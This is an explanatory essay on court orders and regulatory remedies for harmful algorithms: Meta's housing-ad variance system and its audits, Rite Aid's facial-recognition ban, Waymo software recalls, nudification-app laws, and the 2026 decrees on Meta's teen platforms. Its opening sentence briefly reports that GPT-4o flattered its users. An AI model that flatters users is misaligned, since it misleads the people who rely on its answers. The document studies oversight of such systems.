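Instructions are the quickest part to change, and OpenAI changed them first when GPT-4o began flattering its users. Defaults are probably the easiest for outsiders to check. They include the time limits and similar changes for children that the California Attorney General announced in a 2026 settlement with Meta. Human procedures can matter more than instructions or defaults, as naviHealth's target for its case managers did.

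Private plaintiffs have occasionally won changes to the software itself. *Beyond Explanation* lists *Louis v. SafeRent*, a 2024 case over software that scores prospective tenants, which ended with a $2.275 million payment and a modified algorithm.

### Why correcting one output can leave similar ones wrong

If a recruiter in Lyon puts one rejected mother back on the shortlist, the software will still subtract the same points from the next applicant with an employment gap. A correction to the software can also be too narrow.

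Suppose a city's chatbot tells a tenant that she has five days to answer an eviction notice, when she has ten. The city adds an instruction to give the right figure whenever someone asks about an eviction notice. A tenant who writes that her landlord "taped a paper to the door", or who asks in Spanish, may still get the wrong figure. Training the model on the corrected answer might correct more of these answers, but it might also lead the chatbot to promise ten days to a tenant whose type of notice allows only three.

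A tester therefore needs one set of questions that rewords the original complaint in as many ways as real tenants might, and another on related subjects where the old answers were right and should stay the same. The tester should also ask each question several times, since the answers may vary.

### Why a fix can lapse after an update

Suppose a benefits agency's fraud software flags claims that score above 80, including 2% of honest claims. A court orders the agency to keep the threshold there. The supplier then releases a new model that tends to give higher scores, and the software now flags 6% of honest claims even though the agency is still obeying the order. A limit on the share of honest claims flagged would have exposed the problem, provided someone measured that share again after the update.

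Fixes in other parts of the system can disappear too. If a supplier corrects a model with extra training but builds the next version from an older copy, the new version will lack the correction unless the supplier repeats it. An instruction written for one model may have less effect on its successor, and the deployer may not know that its supplier has switched models. An order can therefore require notice of each update and new tests before release, including cases that the supplier could not have trained on.

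### The case over Meta's housing advertisements

The most detailed court order over an algorithm's outputs began with a complaint against Facebook, now Meta, filed in August 2018 by an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development rather than by a tenant. This mattered because a person who never sees an advertisement for a flat can't know that Facebook's software showed it to others. The Justice Department sued and settled in June 2022, calling the case its first on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time.

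The changes to Meta's software mattered more than the fine, which was trivial for the company. Meta stopped offering a tool that found people resembling a housing advertiser's existing customers. It also had to change *ad delivery*, the stage at which its software determines who sees an ad. Delivery can favour one group even if the advertiser wants to reach everyone. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) explains that platforms send ads to the people they expect to respond, and that some groups cost more to reach because other advertisers are competing for them.

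The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required a *Variance Reduction System* (VRS), which compares two audiences. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is the part of that group to whom Meta displays the housing ad. The system works in four steps:

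1. It calculates each group's share of the eligible audience, counting people in proportion to how many ads they saw in the past 30 days.
2. Once the ad has run for a while, it calculates each group's share of the *impressions*, the number of times Meta has displayed the ad.
3. It adds up the differences between those shares and halves the total. The result is the *variance*.
4. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for later viewers to bring the shares closer together.

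Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to 10,000 people, half of them women. Over the past 30 days the women saw 600,000 ads and the men saw 400,000, so the eligible shares are 60% and 40%. Meta displays the landlord's ad 2,000 times, 900 times to women (45%) and 1,100 times to men (55%). The variance is

½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15

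or 15%. Meta would have to move 300 of the 2,000 impressions from men to women to match the eligible shares. Moving 100 would reduce the variance to 10%, and moving 200 would reduce it to 5%. Those are the two thresholds in the agreement.

For race, the formula covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. It can hide a large loss for a small group. If the eligible shares are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the delivered shares are 12%, 18%, 60% and 10% in the same order, the variance is exactly 10%, so the ad meets the higher threshold even though Black users received 40% fewer impressions than their eligible share.

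The step that changes the bids uses the latest variance and a statistical summary of the person, but not the person's sex or race, to predict which adjustment will narrow the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the effect is the same as using those traits directly.

Meta's choice of baseline is more questionable. Meta's technical paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), defends the eligible audience as a reasonable baseline because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people. But an advertiser who targets a mostly white region will still reach a mostly white audience, and the VRS will record no problem.

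### Targets and results

The settlement left the numbers to be agreed later and would have lapsed without an agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) reported the agreed figures to the court in January 2023. They are minimums for *coverage*, the share of housing ads that stay within each threshold, and they rose in three stages. The table shows the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

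| Measure | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met its targets, although the final ones still let 19% of these ads exceed the 10% threshold for race. The targets were slightly lower when ads with as few as 300 impressions were included, and Meta's margin over these lower targets shrank as they rose. Guidehouse found 75.6% of the ads within 10% for race in early 2023, against a target of 69.7%, and 81.3% in late 2023, against a target of 80.1%.

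Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented. Every four months, Guidehouse used totals supplied by Meta to recalculate each ad's variance, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse also ran artificial data through Meta's method and found that Meta's sampling of users was consistent with random selection. The results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, though Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold reasonable.

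The reviewer could have asked for more information, because the settlement let it request anything it thought necessary to verify the targets, and a dispute over a request could eventually go to the judge. But nobody had asked it to find out whether more people were seeing housing ads.

### What an independent test found

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads on a budget of $20 each, declaring one ad in each pair as housing so that Meta would apply the VRS. The ads were actually for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta may reject housing ads that aren't declared.

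The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. These figures are approximate because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average delivery of the ads under the VRS. This method may make the system look somewhat more accurate than it is.

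But the ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues use the term *levelling down* for when the system narrows the gap by taking ads away from one group without giving more to the other.

The settlement's terms permitted this because they counted impressions. An ad that Meta shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal impressions for both sexes, though it reaches 100 times as many men. The terms also gave an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads from the limit, almost 79% of impressions would be exempt. They did not show that Meta had done this, but no one could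 detect it from the coverage figures alone.

Meta also voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. The researchers ran the same hair-product ad labeled as a housing, job or credit ad. About 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users when it was labeled as a housing ad, compared with 55% to 60% as a job or credit ad and 60% to 65% without the VRS. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the VRS more strictly where a court could enforce it.

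*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the legal advocacy group Upturn, turned these findings into minimum standards for future orders. The standards include counting people instead of impressions, covering large ads as well as small ones, and giving outside auditors enough data to check the results.

A different design might also have cost less. Imana and colleagues found that splitting one budget into separate campaigns for each group reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS. Corpus and Koenecke used a similar split for a state agency's Google ads, which were aimed at small-business owners but had gone disproportionately to men. They set aside a separate share of the budget for people whose sex Google had not guessed, and reduced the skew without excluding them. A landlord can't do this alone, because platforms forbid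 housing advertisers to target people by sex. Meta would have to build the split into its system, and a judge would have to accept that the system openly uses people's sex.

### After June 2026

The order ended on June 27, 2026, four years after the court entered it. That ended Meta's duty to run the VRS on housing ads, the reviewer's role, and the judge's power to enforce the settlement. Meta may still be running the system, which Corpus and Koenecke described as in use in June 2026, but nobody outside the company can tell from published figures how well it works now. The last reviewer's report listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's page about the case dates from late 2024. As of July 2026, Meta's page, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), had no entry after December 2023.

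The order's term did not depend on how well Meta performed. If variance had risen sharply in May 2026, the order would still have ended in June unless the two sides or the judge had acted. The return of California's prisons, by contrast, depends on a review of each one. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but federal agencies have stopped relying on disparate impact, so another case like this looks unlikely for now.

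### Rite Aid and the deletion of models

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had taken no reasonable steps to prevent false matches, and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. Apologizing to one of those customers would not have changed the software or the photographs it used to identify people.

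In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to tell its suppliers to do the same. If Rite Aid used such technology again after the ban, it would have to test the technology for errors, tell customers when it added them to a database, and stop using the technology if it could not control the risks. The privacy group EPIC noted that the order also provided for independent assessments.

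The deletion rule prevents a company from keeping a model it built with unlawful data after removing the data. Compliance is very hard to verify, because an inspector can find a forgotten copy but can't prove that none exists. Rite Aid's records would not have helped because, according to the FTC's complaint, the company had carried out many of its security checks on suppliers orally and had no documents to back them up.

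Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, about three years before the ban would have expired, so the order's later safeguards never came into use. The order did not bind other retailers, which could keep using similar systems.

### Software recalls of robotaxis

In December 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a pickup truck in Phoenix that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. Minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which had misjudged how the pickup would move, whereas two human drivers might have made unrelated mistakes. Waymo changed the software across its fleet and in February 2024 filed a recall of 444 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A recall for this kind of fault can mean sending new software to every car, so owners don't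 have to take them to a garage.

A recall can reach the whole fleet within weeks and still fail to fix the fault. Waymo issued one in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and said that every car had had the corrected software since November 17. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the November 17 update. That is worrying, though Waymo's cars may also have driven many more miles in the later period. The regulator needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses to know whether the cars now pass a smaller share of them.

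Closed roads have caused similar trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after some had driven into closed freeway construction zones (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The June fix either did not work or did not cover enough situations.

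Days before the November recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault and had reported no collisions or injuries from it. Withdrawing the cars from one type of road protected people while engineers worked on the software, and let Waymo continue elsewhere. Regulators of other AI systems could do the same, for example by stopping a benefits tool from handling self-employed people until its supplier fixes how it averages their income.

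### Removing sexual images or banning the tools

The United States and the European Union have intervened at different points to address AI-made sexual images of real people. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces the platforms' duties.

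Suppose a student uses an app to make 30 fake nude pictures of a classmate from a holiday photograph and posts them on three platforms. The classmate has to find the pictures and send each platform a request to remove them. If the student then makes another picture from the same photograph, the classmate has to start again because the new picture is not an identical copy. The platforms can obey the law every time while the app goes on producing images of her and of other people.

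The EU's Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to the AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children and has applied since December 2, 2026. A regulator can act against an app for what it produces, so a victim doesn't need to find an image first. An app that advertises its ability to undress people should be easy to identify, but a general image generator is harder to assess because the regulator has to test whether its safeguards hold against users who disguise their requests.

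The ban will not remove pictures already online or affect a model that someone runs on a home computer. The American removal procedure can help with pictures from either source if they appear on a covered platform. Both approaches can also lead to errors. A platform with 48 hours to decide may remove a lawful picture to be safe, and a developer worried about the ban may block medical or artistic images. Victims need the removal procedure most urgently, but only the ban does much to protect people who have not yet been targeted.

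### Who pays for a system-level remedy

A change that reduces total errors can still create new ones. Suppose a benefits model wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, 800 with irregular earnings and 200 with steady ones. After a court order, the new version wrongly refuses 300 people in each group. Total errors fall by 400, but 100 more people with steady earnings now lose benefits they are entitled to. They probably took no part in the lawsuit. Poor families similarly had no say when states cut their cash assistance to pay for better prisons.

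The overseer can look for these people in advance by running both versions on the same random sample and reading the cases where their answers differ. It might still approve the change, since 400 fewer wrongful refusals is a large gain. But it should introduce the new version gradually and keep individual appeals open, because the newly wronged applicants will have no other quick way to get their money.

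People who did nothing wrong can also end up paying for a system-level remedy. Meta's system raised the price of ads for housing advertisers, so a landlord with a fixed budget reached fewer tenants of every kind. A judge could have required Meta to absorb the increase or keep total reach from falling.

Deletion and withdrawal have less obvious drawbacks. A deleted model can't harm anyone again, but it may be the best evidence for a customer who wants to sue over an earlier mistake, so a deletion order should let the court keep a sealed copy. Withdrawal returns decisions to whatever process the deployer used before. Removing Michigan's unemployment software would have stopped the worst of the errors, but the state would also have had to retrain the staff who made false fraud findings alongside it.

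## Two court decrees over Meta in 2026, one with an auditor and one without

In August 2026 two American courts ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram for children and teenagers. The orders differ most in how Meta's compliance will be checked. Judge Bryan Biedscheid in Santa Fe, New Mexico, issued a decree on August 6 after a trial and refused to appoint a monitor. On August 26 a court in Oakland, California, entered a settlement between Meta and 52 attorneys general that provides for an independent auditor. Both orders deal with feeds, recommendations and software that predicts a user's age, and New Mexico's also restricts chatbots.

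### How New Mexico proved a public nuisance

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, for a total of $375 million. Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, to decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance, which in New Mexico means an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public.

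Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court could order a factory to stop its emissions but could not demolish it or obstruct production. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Biedscheid accepted the comparison and ruled against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. The harm was public because it spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

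Some of the strongest evidence came from Meta's own files. According to an internal document from June 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers (adults who befriend children to abuse them). A parent who complained about one stranger's message could not have discovered that figure.

The evidence on mental health was more disputed. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established causation. Ward's estimate also covers all social media, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube (73%) or TikTok (57%) every day than Instagram (50%).

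Biedscheid found that Meta was a substantial cause but not the only one. He ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He cut the 15-year programme proposed by the state's expert to five years and reduced the amount to reflect Meta's market share. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that a separate New Mexico case ended in October with a $25 billion judgment against Meta for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters.

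### What Meta has to do in New Mexico

For five years, the decree requires Meta to:

- limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day
- stop most push notifications to them at night and during school hours
- never recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to it
- have a person review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours
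- prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors, and prevent adults from using them to simulate such exchanges with a minor.

Meta may not weaken these protections without the state's written agreement or a court order. It has to file a progress report with the court every June and December.

Most of these rules work only if Meta knows who is a child. Biedscheid thought he could not order strict age checks, because federal law restricts the collection of data from children under 13. He mostly adopted Meta's own proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Within two years, Meta must try to build a model that predicts whether a user is under 13. If its systems estimate that a user is under 13, Meta must ask for proof of age and mark the account for deletion if it receives none within 30 days. Users can appeal a wrong estimate.

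The multistate settlement requires Meta to meet accuracy thresholds for age prediction within a year. A model can meet such a threshold and still make serious errors. In March 2024, Instagram had about 195,000 users aged 13 to 17 and 1.03 million adult users in New Mexico. Suppose a model wrongly classifies 2% of the adults as teenagers and 10% of the teenagers as adults. It would make about 40,000 mistakes among 1.23 million people, so it would be almost 97% accurate, but roughly 19,500 teenagers would lose their protections. An overseer should therefore set a separate threshold for each age group.

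The chatbot rule has no threshold. Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's surprise that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed, and he ordered the company to "prohibit and prevent" the exchanges. Under a strict reading, one failure is a breach, and no language model will refuse perfectly. By the rule of three, even 3,000 test conversations without a failure would not prove compliance. The rule also leaves "romantic" undefined, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that helps a 15-year-old write a love poem would break it.

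### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

New Mexico also asked for changes to the algorithms that choose what people see, but Biedscheid granted none. He found the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought they would interfere with Meta's business so much that they amounted to putting the factory in receivership. He also thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, because they would directly change how Meta displays that content.

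Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could give safety and well-being more weight when it ranks posts. That aim is sensible, but it would make a poor court order because it doesn't specify how much more. Meta could raise the weight by 1% and claim to have complied, the state could insist on 50%, and the judge would have no standard for choosing between them.

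The ban on recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults is much easier to enforce. Meta may design its algorithm as it likes, but a single forbidden recommendation shows a breach. So Biedscheid restricted what the algorithm may produce, though he refused to redesign it.

Such rules only cover harms that someone can describe in advance. If a feed shows a 14-year-old slightly more about dieting every day, it may do so without any single post breaking a rule. Biedscheid recognised that recommendations can trap users in such "rabbit holes", and he found scrolling "irresistibly compelling" for many people. He still left infinite scroll and autoplay in place, partly because Meta's rivals use them too and were not parties to the case. For these features he relied on weekly banners, daily information screens for new teenage users and a public education campaign. Warnings seem a weak remedy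 for a habit that he thought many teenagers could not resist.

### Why he refused a monitor

The state wanted a Child Safety Monitor. Biedscheid returned to the factory analogy and observed that a factory's monitor would normally measure known pollutants against known limits. In that analogy, New Mexico's monitor would also have chosen which pollutants to test, decided how much of each was acceptable and judged whether the factory should make something else. Biedscheid also doubted that one monitor would have useful expertise on everything in the decree, from school materials to police referrals.

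He instead tried to write requirements that anyone could check. If Meta fails to meet one, the state can ask him for further orders or penalties. The state's justice department can delegate the checking to other bodies, such as the education department for teaching materials. He also kept the power to appoint a monitor or special master for a particular requirement if disputes over it keep returning to court.

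He was right to worry about a monitor who could both set a limit and measure compliance with it. But he could have set the limits himself and appointed someone only to measure compliance, as judges did in the prison cases. Without a monitor, the state will depend heavily on Meta's own reports. Biedscheid had already found Meta's public reports on harmful content inadequate. Nathaniel Lubin, another expert witness, had testified that those reports reflect how well the company detects problems rather than how common the problems are.

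The decree's target for detecting new images of child sexual abuse has the same weakness. Meta must report its current detection rate and improve it by at least 5% by the end of the five years. If users post 1,000 such images and Meta's software finds 600, the rate is 60%, but Meta can't calculate it without estimating how many images it missed. Meta could have people check a random sample of posts, but such images are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. The decree does not prescribe a method or require anyone outside Meta to check the estimate.

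Two other provisions partly compensate. Meta must keep its data library open to researchers, and university oversight boards, not Meta, decide which researchers qualify. A person must also review reports of new abuse images before Meta sends them to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. The commander of the state's internet crimes unit had testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips", and that about 75% of them required a warrant because no human at Meta had looked at them first.

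### The multistate judgment

Meta settled the other case less than ten days into a trial brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. It admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the guaranteed payments at $12 billion, with about $5 billion more if Meta's rivals accept similar rules and payments. The obligations last ten years.

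Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers received the agreement at six in the morning and entered it the same day. According to the Daily Journal, she worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them, but she refused to prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

Fortune (2026) reported that the settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day by default and blocks access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can raise the daily cap. The default cap allows 60 hours in a 30-day month, a third less than New Mexico's limit, but a parent can remove that difference.

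The states obtained more on feeds by agreement than Biedscheid thought he could order. EPIC notes that teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and switch to a non-personalised chronological feed, and that parents can make either the default. A company can agree to change how it presents posts without a judge having to decide whether the Constitution allows a court to order the change. Teenagers will still get the personalised feed unless someone changes the setting.

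The settlement also addresses Biedscheid's concern about rivals. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap become subject to equivalent rules through settlements, legislation or verified voluntary compliance, Meta must pay more, extend the night block and tighten the daily limit. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the extra payments would ever fall due, since those companies were not parties to the case.

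### How the audit works

The auditor serves for about five years, and Meta pays. The process has six steps:

1. A committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, drawn from both political parties, agrees with Meta on a qualified and independent auditor.
2. The auditor follows a work plan, and the metrics it uses need approval.
3. Meta gives the auditor access to staff, systems, internal documents and raw data.
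4. The auditor produces a draft report and then a final one. It can also take concerns directly to the committee.
5. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a corrective plan. The auditor's other recommendations do not bind the company.
6. The states keep the full reports confidential, and the public gets summaries.

The second step largely answers Biedscheid's objection, because the auditor does not have the final say on the standards it applies. The auditor's access to raw data matters just as much, since the reviewer in the 2022 housing settlement relied on Meta's totals.

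It is less clear whether the audit will measure results. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) expects the auditor and the states to assess both the implementation and the efficacy of the new features. Bansal and Hendrix describe the auditor's access more narrowly, as what it needs to evaluate implementation. Suppose Meta applies the two-hour limit to every account it knows belongs to a teenager, and a fifth of those teenagers open second accounts with false birth dates. Meta would have fully implemented the limit, but many teenagers would still use Instagram as much as before.

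### When answering complaints becomes a target

The consent judgment requires Meta to answer 90% of certain reports from teenagers within six hours. The way Meta handles individual complaints is therefore used to judge the whole system's compliance. A girl who reports a stranger's sexual messages should get a quick answer, and her report also counts towards the response rate, which the auditor can check.

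If Meta receives 10,000 such reports in a month and answers 9,000 in time, it meets the target. The other 1,000 could be the most complicated cases, or reports in languages for which Meta has few moderators. The target also measures only speed, so a wrong answer given after five minutes counts toward it. The auditor could address both problems by rechecking a random sample of the answers and breaking down the late ones by language and complaint type.

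New Mexico allows 48 hours, rather than six, for reports of child sexual exploitation, but its rule covers every report and requires a human reviewer. A six-hour limit is better for a child being blackmailed that evening, provided the answer is right.

A teenager can't enforce the six-hour rule, because the consent judgment bars private enforcement. If Meta ignores her report, she has to hope that the auditor or an attorney general notices a pattern. She can still sue over her own injuries, since the settlement leaves the claims of individuals and school districts intact.

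### The two decrees compared

| | New Mexico | Multistate judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Meta, though the state may check or ask another body to | Meta and an independent auditor |
| Who sets the standards | The judge, who adopted many of Meta's proposals | Meta and the states by agreement, with approval needed for the auditor's metrics |
| Who sees the results | Anyone, because Meta files its progress reports in the court record | The states see full reports, and the public sees summaries |
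| What follows a breach | The state can ask for further orders or penalties, and the judge can appoint a monitor for a disputed term | Meta writes a corrective plan for a material weakness, and the states can go to court |
| How long it lasts | Five years | Ten years, with an auditor for about five |

Meta writes the public progress reports in New Mexico, while an independent auditor writes the reports under the multistate judgment, of which the public sees only summaries. An independent report that the public can read, with users' private details removed, would be better than either. The multistate judgment also leaves about five years in which Meta still has obligations but no auditor checks whether it meets them.

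### What critics and defenders say

Swift (2026) reported in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the settlement, and described the role as an example of enforcement power that New Mexico did not get. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against technology companies' influence on children, told Bansal and Hendrix that the audit would ensure the protections are "actually effective", but that depends on whether the auditor is allowed to measure their effects.

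Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta and testified for the states' case, wants the company's obligations to cover results. He argues that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience, because Meta's own account is not enough. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies platforms, welcomes outside verification but objects that confidential reports won't let parents judge the risks for themselves. Both criticisms are persuasive, and the states could have met Allen's by publishing more, without changing any feature of Instagram.

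Other critics object to the safeguards themselves. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, thinks the settlement relies too much on parents and too little on changing the default algorithm. EPIC calls the new commitments an improvement but says most follow laws that a growing number of states already have, and many overlap with what Meta already claims to offer. The overlapping commitments still add something, since Meta can withdraw a voluntary feature whenever it likes but needs permission to drop one that a judgment requires.

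New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the multistate deal weaker than his state's order, according to Fortune. It is weaker on chatbots and human review, but not on independent measurement. KANW (2026) reported that he called his state's judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) responds to critics of the multistate deal by arguing that neither side gets everything it wanted in a voluntary settlement.

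### Appeals and first deadlines

Meta said in August that it would appeal the New Mexico ruling. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the company had no deadline for introducing the safeguards and that they would protect only children in that state. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year term pauses until the appeal ends, so Meta can't use up the term by appealing. New Mexico's children may still wait longer for the full benefit.

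By early December 2026, neither decree was more than four months old, so neither could yet show lasting effects. Meta's first progress report in New Mexico is due on December 31, unless an appeal delays it. Under the multistate judgment, the audit depends on the states and Meta agreeing on an auditor, and Meta has until August 2027 to meet the age-prediction thresholds.

### What would carry over to a general-purpose AI model

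Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers should take the settlement as a warning that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to protect children. Courts could reuse several of its terms in cases such as those against OpenAI. A deadline for answering complaints would work as well for a chatbot company as for Instagram. So would an auditor with access to raw data, but because the data would be private conversations, the auditor would need to remove names and read only a sample.

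New Mexico's rule against weakening protections would suit AI models, because an update can undo an earlier fix. A court could forbid any release that scores worse than the previous version on the same safety tests. It could also copy the ban on sexualised exchanges with minors, preferably with a maximum failure rate and an agreed set of test conversations.

The legal obstacles might also be smaller. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for information that someone else provides, whereas a chatbot's answer comes largely from the company's own model. Biedscheid raised neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment when he restricted Meta's chatbots, though other judges may see AI-generated speech differently.

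The rules on feeds would not carry over to chatbots. A chatbot has no like counts to hide and no chronological version for a teenager to choose. A daily time limit would be easy to add, but it would cut off a pupil doing homework as well as one who has become dependent on the chatbot's company. Harmful advice is also harder to identify than a forbidden recommendation. Meta's logs can show that Instagram suggested a child's account to a stranger, but someone has to read a conversation to judge whether a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself.

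Age prediction is also limited by what a company can see of its users. Meta runs Instagram and can watch how each account behaves. A supplier of a general-purpose model often sells access to other businesses, which build their own apps on it, and the supplier may never learn who is typing. An order that covers only the supplier's own chatbot would miss those users. To reach them, the court would also have to bind the businesses that deploy the model, or require the supplier to make age checks a condition of access.
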